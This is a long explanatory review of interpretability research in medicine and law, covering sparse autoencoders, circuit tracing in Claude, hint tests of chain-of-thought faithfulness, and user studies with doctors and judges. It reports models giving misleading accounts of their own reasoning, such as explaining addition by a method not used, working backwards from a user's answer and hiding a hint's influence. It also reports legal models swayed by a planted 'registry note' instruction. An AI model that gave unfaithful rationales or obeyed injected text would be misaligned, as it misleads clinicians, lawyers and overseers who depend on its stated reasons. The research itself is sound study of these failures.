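A hospital that doesn't want a black-box risk score or image classifier can look for an interpretable model that does the same job, but large language models have no such substitute. No point score or decision tree can summarise a patient's notes, suggest a diagnosis and draft a letter in one conversation. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) describes hospitals piloting language models for paperwork and decision support while patients consult them directly. Legal software uses them to reach conclusions and to name the statute or precedent behind each one.

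A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Anyone who wants to know why the model gave an answer can examine the activity inside the network or read the reasoning the model writes.

### Separating the concepts inside a network

A single neuron in a language model typically responds to several unrelated things. One likely cause is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes a list z of neuron activities, converts it into a longer list h in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds the original list from h:

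h = max(0, Wₑ(z − b_d) + bₑ)

ẑ = W_d h + b_d

Wₑ and W_d are tables of weights, and bₑ and b_d are lists of constants. Researchers call the entries of h features. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise

loss = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ Σ hᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt list. The second is a penalty on active features, and the constant λ sets its strength.

Suppose a network has only two neurons and uses them for three concepts. "Fever" raises the first neuron by 1, "fracture" raises the second by 1, and "pregnancy" raises both. If both neurons read 1 and λ is 0.1, the possible descriptions are:

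| Active features | Rebuilt activity | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Fever | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Fever and fracture | 1, 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Pregnancy | 1, 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The penalty favours the description with the fewest features. That description is wrong if the patient has both a fever and a fracture. With only two neurons, the network itself could not distinguish the two cases. Real networks have thousands of neurons, and few concepts are relevant to any one text, so such clashes should be much rarer.

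The autoencoder learns features without a preset list of concepts. People or other language models then name each feature based on the texts or images that activate it most.

### Uses on medical images

The same technique works on image networks, where it could help to find shortcuts. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) applied it to a network trained on pathology slides, turning 768 numbers per image patch into 3,840 features. Using 8,141 prostate cancer samples, each digitised with two scanners, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the features which scanner an image came from. They then switched off the features that pointed most strongly to the second scanner and used the rest to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

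| Input to the prediction | AUC, familiar scanners | AUC, four unfamiliar types of image |
|---|---|---|
| The network's original numbers | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| All 3,840 features | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| 256 scanner features switched off | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| 3,500 scanner features switched off | 0.692 | 0.622 |

The gains were about one percentage point, and on one of the four unfamiliar types the AUC fell from 0.605 to 0.586. Some of the scanner features also responded to tissue, so switching them off may remove medical information. More usefully, 340 features predicted relapse about as well as the whole network did. A pathologist could review that many, but none has yet done so systematically.

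In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used 909,873 CT and MRI images and report that ten features recovered 87.8% of one network's performance at recognising anatomy. The network's AUC was 0.907, so the ten features had an AUC of about 0.80. Since guessing has an AUC of 0.5, they kept about 73% of the network's advantage over guessing.

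The researchers tested whether the features had clear meanings by having a language model describe each of 100 features from the images that activated it. A separate copy of the model then tried to pick the right description out of five. It succeeded for 70 features of one network and 83 of another, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The study shows that the features track anatomy and scan type, but not that they would help a radiologist understand a diagnosis, because no human expert checked the descriptions and the image collection leaves out diseased organs.

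### Random features that score almost as well

Features can look meaningful even if the autoencoder has learned little. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to the weight-scrambling test for saliency maps. They built autoencoders that restricted either the features' directions or their patterns of activity to random values, and scored them on the usual measures.

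| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting known properties from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's behaviour by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A high score on these measures is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts the network uses. The results don't prove that the trained features are meaningless, because the measures may be too crude to detect a real difference.

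Wesp and colleagues included a random comparison, but they randomised the image network, not the autoencoder. Features from the random network were much worse at recognising anatomy, with an AUC of at most 0.65, even though the autoencoder sometimes rebuilt that network's activity very accurately. The trained network's results therefore cannot have come from the autoencoder alone, but the comparison does not test whether random features of the trained network would have done as well as the learned ones.

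### Tracing a diagnosis through a language model

A list of active features doesn't show how the model gets from a question to an answer. Circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed at Anthropic, tries to find the steps in between:

1. Researchers train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activity, while a transcoder uses sparse features to imitate what the layer does to its input. In Anthropic's version, a feature can contribute to the output of every later layer.
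2. For one prompt, they replace the original neurons with these features. They add correction terms so that the output matches the original exactly, and hold fixed the attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens.
3. They calculate the direct effect of each feature on each later one, which is the first feature's activity times the weight connecting them.
4. Software removes the features and connections that matter least. This typically cuts the number of features and other elements to a tenth and keeps about 80% of the behaviour explained. People then group similar features and label the groups.
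5. To test the resulting diagram, they suppress a group of features in the original model and see whether its output changes as the diagram predicts.

The transcoder's loss resembles the autoencoder's:

loss = Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × ‖W‖ × a)

Here y is a layer's output, ŷ is the imitation of that output, a is a feature's activity, ‖W‖ is the size of the feature's outgoing weights, and c is a constant. Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how strongly.

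Without the correction terms in step 2, the largest transcoder for a small test model predicted the same next token as that model on only 50% of prompts. The test left out prompts on which the model was wrong or very confident, so the figure might be higher for ordinary text.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In one prompt, a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. When asked which one other symptom to check for, the model answered "visual disturbances". Its next most likely answer was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

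The prompt did not contain the word "preeclampsia", but features for it were active inside the model. In the diagram, features for the patient's condition activated the preeclampsia features, with pregnancy contributing most and blood pressure second. The preeclampsia features then activated features for other symptoms of preeclampsia, including the two likely answers. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active, but more weakly.

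The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features. The features for its symptoms switched off, and the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders. This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate diagnosis, because suppressing the features in the original model produced an answer that fitted the alternative diagnosis. A saliency map over the words of the prompt could have highlighted "30 weeks gestation" but could not have shown the intermediate diagnosis.

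Lindsey and colleagues call the case simple, with textbook symptoms. They also examined a harder case, a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain, which helps distinguish heart failure from a blocked coronary artery. The researchers could not tell from the diagram whether the model had compared the two diagnoses or had been influenced by how dangerous a blocked artery is.

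The researchers estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these cover only a small fraction of what happens in the model. The method also cannot explain the attention patterns it holds fixed, so it may show that blood pressure affected the diagnosis without showing why the model drew on that part of the notes. When the method works, a trained researcher needs one to two hours to understand a typical diagram, and longer to test it. That is practical for investigating a suspected fault but not for checking the model's answer for every patient.

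Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the work. In describing it, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the field to biology rather than engineering because nobody designed the mechanisms they study.

The diagrams can also be systematically wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a toy model whose workings were known. The transcoder sometimes replaced a chain of steps with direct links that gave the same output, and the penalty on active features encouraged this. In the pregnancy example, such a diagram would connect the symptoms directly to "visual disturbances" and leave out the diagnosis. The paper found preliminary signs of the same problem in real language models. Suppressing features in the original model, as in step 5, is therefore an essential part of the method.

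### Why a written rationale need not be the cause

A model's own explanation takes seconds to read and is sometimes right. After answering "visual disturbances", Claude wrote that the symptoms strongly suggested preeclampsia, which matches what the researchers found in its inner workings.

Claude wrongly explained how it had done a simple sum. It correctly gave 36 + 59 as 95 and, when asked how, described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. A circuit diagram of its computation instead showed two calculations running side by side. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

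Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through weight adjustments that reduce its errors, so its explanation need not match its method. By the same reasoning, a model trained on thousands of case reports can write a convincing rationale for a diagnosis whether or not the rationale reflects how it reached that diagnosis.

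A chain of thought is more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterwards, because the model writes it before the answer and each token becomes input for the next, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But the answer can also influence the reasoning. In another experiment, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it could not calculate directly, and the user said he had got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that the product was 4. The diagram showed that it had obtained 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer. When the researchers changed that answer, Claude's stated calculation changed to fit. On an easier problem, finding the square root of 0.64, Claude did the calculation and got the right result whatever the user suggested.

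Developers can accidentally train a model to write reasons that fit an outcome it already has. *JPO (2026)* describes a system that predicts criminal judgments and learns from rationales written by another language model. That second model had seen the real judgment, and in early experiments it worked backwards from it. When the developers made it reason forwards from the facts, the trained system predicted sentences better. Legal experts also edited one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 test cases, and the system's predictions changed more reliably when they should have. This shows that the predictions depend on the right facts, but the written reasoning could still play no part in producing them.

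### Hints in medical exam questions

Outside researchers can test a model's chain of thought without access to its internals. They ask a question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the cue.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues found that models could follow a cue, such as the position of the correct answer in earlier examples, and give other reasons for their choice without mentioning the cue. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues found similar omissions in newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

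Afolabi and colleagues ran the test on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, using three leading commercial models from 2025. The cue was a sentence such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." These are the results when the hint was wrong:

| Model | Chose the hinted answer | Fall in accuracy | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost none |
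| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost none |

When the hint was right, all three models scored 99% or 100%. A doctor who includes her own suspected diagnosis in the question may therefore get it repeated back with supporting reasons, and mistake this for a second opinion.

Not every cue had this effect. When the correct answer to every worked example before a question was B, the models wrongly chose B in only 1–2% of cases, unlike the older models that Turpin and colleagues tested. The explicit hint was also an extreme case, since it is somewhat reasonable for a model trained to follow instructions to rely on an answer the user states. Following the hint may therefore be excusable, but an explanation that omits it still misleads the reader.

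The last column is less precise than it looks, because software searched the explanations for certain phrases and may have missed subtle mentions. The 51% also covers all of Claude's answers to questions with a wrong hint, including the one-fifth in which it didn't choose the hinted answer and so had less to disclose.

A more basic objection is that leaving out the hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability (2026)* cites the reply that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to look for evidence for option B, and this evidence might then produce the answer. The text would be incomplete, but the steps in it would still have contributed to the answer.

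Afolabi and colleagues also tested the steps in the models' reasoning. Each step had to quote a phrase from the question. The researchers blanked out one quoted phrase at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

They also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, and take this as a sign that the reasoning was often a rationalisation. The comparison is weak, because each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to correct. Overall, the deletions lowered accuracy by one to five percentage points, so the quoted facts helped somewhat.

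The 10% figure could also have an innocent explanation, because some steps may be redundant. If a patient has both high blood pressure in pregnancy and protein in the urine, a doctor who is missing one of these facts may still reach the same diagnosis from the other. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models (2026)* notes that deleting single steps can't distinguish an unnecessary step from a redundant one. The review calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the testing of clinical reasoning. It found no clinical study that compared a model's written reasoning with its internal activity.

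### Naming the law and following it

In law, a rationale normally names the rule that decides the case. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether a model's verdict depends on that rule. They kept the facts of each case the same, changed the legal authority, and recorded whether the verdict changed. In an invented example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters. A model should find a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, but probably not of Article 3, which forbids torture.

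They tested seven openly available models, much smaller than the leading commercial ones, on about 30 cases per task. When told to name the governing authority, the models named the right one in 67–100% of their answers. Their verdicts changed less often:

| Task | Change of authority | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases | Article 8 replaced with Article 3 | 31–59% |
| US Supreme Court cases | Criminal procedure replaced with economic activity | 30–77% |
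| Choosing the holding of a US decision | Name of the precedent replaced with "Doe v. Roe" | 0–22% |
| Confidentiality agreements | One obligation replaced with another | 43–50% |

These figures may understate how faithful the models are. In many of the cases, the right verdict is "no" under both authorities, so even a perfect model would not change its answer. The figures in the third row could be low because the surrounding text already contained the substance of the precedent and lacked only its name.

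A fairer test uses only cases in which the right answer does change. The confidentiality agreements provided 12 such cases per model, and the verdict changed in 50–67% of them. Ordinary mistakes could explain much of the shortfall. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly and its errors are independent, its verdict would change in 58% of these cases (0.7² + 0.3²), those where both answers are right or both are wrong. The models' accuracy on this task ranged from 58% to 77%. The experiment therefore shows that naming the right law is poor evidence that the verdict follows from it, but it doesn't show that the law had no effect on the verdicts.

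Rewording the question, which had nothing to do with law, altered 14–23% of the verdicts in the human rights cases. Sadhu and colleagues also hid a false "registry note" among the facts, with an instruction to find a violation. The models' verdicts agreed with the note in 73–96% of cases, but many would have done so without it. The note changed 19–41% of the verdicts, which is a serious weakness when the opposing party writes some of the documents that a model reads.

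Work on models' internal activity also suggests that their stated reasoning can differ from their inner workings. Sadhu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Li and colleagues read a model's current answer from its internal activity at each step of its reasoning. Across nine models, that answer matched the answer in the written reasoning at only 61.9% of steps.

### Checking the argument instead of its cause

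A common reply is that human experts rationalise too. A judge may sense early which side should win and then look for law to support it, and an experienced doctor may recognise a disease before she can say how. Courts and hospitals accept their written reasons anyway, because other people can check whether those reasons are sound.

When a model's whole argument is on the page, a reader can check it without knowing how the model reached its conclusion. Suppose a model concludes that an appeal is too late because the statute allows 30 days and the appellant filed on day 34. A lawyer can look up the statute, count the days and check for exceptions. If everything is correct, so is the conclusion, even if the model reached it by following a hint. Sadhu and colleagues likewise distinguish checking that a citation is real and accurate from showing that the verdict depends on it, and the late appeal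 needs only the first check.

Checking a model's stated reasons works less well when the law leaves room for choice. If a judge may impose any sentence between two and five years, a model can write sound reasons for either end of the range. The defendant's name might determine which reasons it writes, and a reader who checked them would find no error.

When a model interprets a medical image, its written explanation contains only part of the evidence. For example, a model may report that a breast mass is probably malignant because its margin is irregular. A radiologist can check the margin, but an irregular margin alone doesn't establish malignancy, and the explanation can't show how the model weighed the margin against everything else in the image. If the model reports a tumour where the radiologist sees nothing, its description gives her little to check.

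A language model's risk estimate can be wrong even when every reason it gives is true. For example, a model might say that a man has a 70% chance of rearrest because he is 22 and has four prior arrests. Both facts may be correct, but no argument from them can establish that the chance is 70% rather than 50%. Only records of what happened to similar people can show which figure is closer, and they would show it equally well if the model gave no reasons. The model's figure is no more accurate even if doctors and judges also rationalise their estimates.

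A lawyer can run the same case through a model again with a hint removed from the prompt, or with a different name or statute, and see whether the answer changes. She can't do this with a human expert such as a judge, who can't forget a case and decide it again. But the lawyer can test only for influences she thinks of, and one she misses may affect every case in which people use that model.

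## Experiments on doctors, patients and judges

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if people make better decisions with it. Researchers test this by showing some people a model's prediction alone and others the same prediction with an explanation. They include cases in which the model is wrong, because people tend to follow a machine's advice even then, a tendency called automation bias. A good explanation should weaken this bias, but in most of the experiments explanations did not, and in some they strengthened it.

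### Heat maps from a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice that a model relies on a shortcut. The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

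The first two cases came without AI and served as a baseline. The next six came with a model's predictions. The model was reasonably accurate for three of these, and the researchers had deliberately biased it for the other three. One biased model gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older. A random half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the X-ray areas each prediction was based on. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

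Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points:

| Advice | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction alone | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model, with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, prediction alone | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

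The heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have made no difference, or they may have prevented up to about two-thirds of the loss, but they did not prevent all of it. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have.

The saliency maps in this experiment plainly highlighted the wrong places, so the problem was not that they failed to reflect what the network relied on, as such maps often do. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice the wrong locations and stop relying on the model. But a clinician has to know already that a highlighted patch over the bones is a reason to distrust a pneumonia prediction, because the map does not explain it. The experiment was also an online survey with only three biased cases per person, and a doctor who used one model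 for months might learn to recognise a bad map.

### Written explanations for lay people and physicians

A written explanation needs less interpretation than a heat map, and language models can produce one for any prediction. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared four ways of presenting a network's diagnosis of a skin photograph:

- the prediction and the network's confidence in it, with no explanation
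- a Grad-CAM heat map
- similar photographs with the same diagnosis
- a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's language model that can also analyse images

They also varied when participants saw the AI's diagnosis. Some participants made their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's and could revise their answer. Others answered with the AI's diagnosis visible from the start, then reconsidered after it was hidden. Each participant used one display and one order throughout.

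*Nature Medicine* published the study on August 4, 2026, under a different title. The figures here come from the preprint. The figures DHInsights gives for the published version in *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) match them.

In the first experiment, 623 lay people each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether they showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that the network was right about ten and wrong about two. Accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it, mostly because people recognised more of the harmless moles. The changes for each display, again in percentage points, were:

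| Display | Advice right | Advice wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every type of explanation made people follow the network more, whether it was right or wrong. Written explanations had the largest effect, and the extra harm they caused compared with the prediction alone was statistically significant. They still produced the best overall result because the network was right five times out of six.

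GPT-4V wrote reasons for a diagnosis made by a different network, so its text could not faithfully describe how that network reached the diagnosis. In one case, the network mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs but often applied diagnostic criteria to features that were unclear or only partly present. Lay people cannot easily tell when a criterion has been misapplied in this way. When the network was right, they were more inclined to follow its advice if it came with a written explanation than if it came with a heat map or similar photographs, and this was most noticeable for explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor.

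In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing in up to three diagnoses for each photograph, which could show any of 34 skin conditions. The network was right in about 79% of cases. The physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI raised this by 21.5 points. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with a written explanation. This difference of 8.1 points was not statistically significant, so the result is better evidence that written explanations did not help than that they did harm. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best without an explanation, which is true of the averages.

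Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the physicians' expertise. The result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the network's wrong one would have followed bad advice without lowering her score.

The researchers gave the same photographs to 320 medical students to separate expertise from the difficulty of the task. More of the students than of the physicians were "deferential", meaning they gave right answers only when the network was also right. This measure has a similar problem, because it partly reflects lack of skill. If someone has an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each photograph correctly and the network is wrong about two of them, that person will miss both 78% of the time even if they ignore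 the network. This problem also weakens the study's finding that deferential people had been less accurate before they saw the AI's advice.

The order of presentation did not affect final accuracy in either experiment. Seeing the AI's diagnosis first increased the share of deferential people by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay people, which could be due to chance, and by 19 points among physicians who read written explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the increase among physicians as a weak point in their resistance to bad advice. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

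### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

A study of more specialised doctors seems to contradict these results. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

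| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy | How often they followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. It was 7.2 points larger than the gain from a brief diagnosis, and that difference was also significant, but its confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 14.2.

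Spitzer and colleagues think that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. Their data support this only in comparison with the ranked list, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a brief diagnosis. Both comparisons also depend on very few patients, since GPT-4 was wrong in only four of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step.

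Part of the gain probably came from more accurate advice. GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when asked to reason step by step than when asked for a brief diagnosis. If every radiologist went from wrong to right on that case, their average accuracy would rise by five points. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant benefit in the cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong. The researchers note that this comparison excludes the cases where advice made the most difference, and a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The explanations may well have helped, but probably by less than 7.2 points.

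GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, including those who had its advice. The radiologists would have done better on these cases by accepting all its diagnoses, but that would have been hard to know in advance. A hospital that required radiologists to always accept GPT-4's diagnoses would lose its only check on the model's errors.

### Medical students and persuasive reasons

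*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of explanations separately for right and wrong advice. In the study, 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital each received 15 cases, with five possible drugs per case. They divided 100 points among the drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be correct. They then saw advice from another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, and divided the points again. The advice was right 73.4% of the time, while the students had scored 61.7% on a similar test without help.

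About half of the students also saw GPT-4o's reasons. These raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong, for an average gain of 3.3 points. An undated version of the study, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6. It also reports an average gain of 3.2 points, but its other figures imply only 1.9. This report uses the 2025 version's figures because they are consistent with one another.

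Khanna and colleagues trace the harm to the way language models write. People often hesitate or hedge when they are unsure, and listeners notice. A language model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, so readers get no such warning from its prose. The students changed their estimates as if the model were 88% accurate in cases where it was right and 79% accurate in cases where it was wrong.

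Showing the model's uncertainty did not solve this. Some students saw a split recommendation, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, instead of a single drug. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered students' performance by 6.6 points with split recommendations and by 3.1 points with single ones. The researchers suggest that the explanation removed the doubt that the percentages should have caused.

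They propose showing explanations only when the model's confidence is high, and estimate that this would capture 70% of the greatest possible benefit, compared with 52% if everyone always saw them. But a model can be confidently wrong about a whole group of patients, as Jabbour's biased models were about people over 80. The rule would then show explanations in the cases where they do the most harm.

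### Specialists reading images

Two smaller comparisons suggest that visual explanations add little for specialists who already have a good prediction. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 magnified images of moles and melanomas while eye trackers recorded where they looked. The system explained its diagnoses using the features that dermatologists look for. The dermatologists' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of melanomas and the percentage of moles they identified correctly, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well.

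The difference of 2.8 points is statistically significant, but it amounts to about half an image per dermatologist. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. The dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the system, which suggests that they were thinking harder about those images but doesn't show that they overruled the system in the right cases.

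The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar experiment with 35 neurosurgeons and 25 brain scans. The neurosurgeons' accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and saliency maps. The gain from adding saliency maps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

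### Why the results conflict

Some of the conflict disappears once right and wrong advice are separated. Let w be the share of advice that is wrong. Let the gain be how much explanations raise accuracy when the advice is right, compared with showing the prediction alone, and the loss how much they lower it when the advice is wrong. Then

average effect = (1 − w) × gain − w × loss

For lay people who read written explanations, the gain was 13.4 − 8.6 = 4.8 points and the loss was 21.1 − 14.6 = 6.5 points. For the medical students, the gain was 6.3 and the loss 4.9. If people reacted in the same way however often the model was wrong, the average effects would be:

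| Share of wrong advice | Lay people | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +3.7 points | +5.2 points |
| 25% | +2.0 points | +3.5 points |
| 60% | −2.0 points | −0.4 points |

Experiments will therefore tend to find that explanations help when the model is accurate and harm when it isn't, even if people respond to them in the same way. The three experiments with written explanations all used versions of GPT-4. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so the average effect of explanations may be better today. But a model that is wrong for 10% of all patients may be wrong for 60% of those in a small group. Explanations could then improve a hospital's diagnoses on average while making them worse for that group.

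Averages also give all errors equal weight, although missing a melanoma is far more serious than mistaking a harmless mole for one. Most of the lay people's improvement came from recognising harmless moles, which saves them worry and a visit to the doctor.

Expertise matters because it determines whether the reader can check an explanation. A radiologist who reads that a scan shows several masses in the liver can look for them. A layperson who reads that a mole has an irregular border may see irregularity because the text mentions it. The radiologists could also compare GPT-4's reasoning with facts in the patient descriptions, while the physicians in Xu's study had only a photograph, with no medical history or examination.

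The format of an explanation can matter as much as whether there is one. In the radiology study, the ranked list gave reasons for all five diagnoses, yet radiologists who used it followed wrong advice more than twice as often as those who got a brief diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop considering other possibilities. They also cite research in which suggestions helped doctors when given early but hardly helped when given late, which conflicts with Xu's advice that doctors should decide first. Early advice may influence doctors more, whether it is right or wrong.

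### What clinicians ask for and what helps them

Clinicians in interviews seldom ask how a model works internally. Mingels and Penders (2026) analysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use a model's output in their own setting, while the AI experts emphasised technical details and performance figures.

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and treated a visit from a priest as a strong sign that the patient would soon die. A clinician who inspects the model can see at once that the visit reflects what staff and family already expect, and that the prediction will go wrong if visiting habits change. A reviewer has time to find such a fault before anyone uses the model, whereas the clinicians in Jabbour's study had to notice faults while diagnosing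 a patient.

Clinicians often respond favourably when researchers show them explanations and ask for their opinion. The review of medical imaging studies cites a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM highly for trust and understandability. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, a forerunner of the eye-tracking study, explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses.

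Such ratings are a poor guide to whether explanations improve diagnoses. Spitzer's radiologists found all three kinds of advice about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed by up to 9.7 points depending on the kind they received. Xu's physicians became significantly more confident only when they saw a heat map or a written explanation, yet their accuracy rose most with the prediction alone. A hospital that chose a system based on which one its doctors liked could easily buy one that makes them more confident but no more accurate.

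A doctor's confidence can still be useful if it is higher when she is right. In Xu's study, the correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. A doctor who can tell when she might be wrong can order another test or ask a colleague. Measuring her accuracy on a single photograph does not capture that benefit.

### Catching the errors of a simple model

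All of these experiments used black boxes. Users can see an interpretable model's actual calculation, so one might expect them to catch its mistakes more easily. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) tested this in randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. Everyone received predictions from functionally identical models, but the researchers varied how many inputs the model had and whether participants could see its workings.

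People who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict than people who saw a black box. They were no better at following its predictions when doing so would have helped them. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because the extra information overloaded them.

This result weakens the case for interpretable models as a safeguard when a decision is made. A judge who sees how many points a defendant gets for each prior arrest may focus on the sum and overlook a fact that makes the case unusual. The result weakens the other arguments for such models much less. Being able to work out a prediction still helps a defendant contest a wrong entry, and doctors who review a model before use have time to study each part.

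### A transparent score in court

The best evidence on judges comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score that courts in dozens of American jurisdictions use after an arrest. Its nine inputs are the person's age and eight facts about criminal history. The PSA rates the risks of missing a court date and of a new crime from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violent crime. A local formula then turns these ratings into a recommendation. The printout shows the ratings, the nine inputs and the past events behind them, so the judge and the defence can check the score in a way that COMPAS does not allow.

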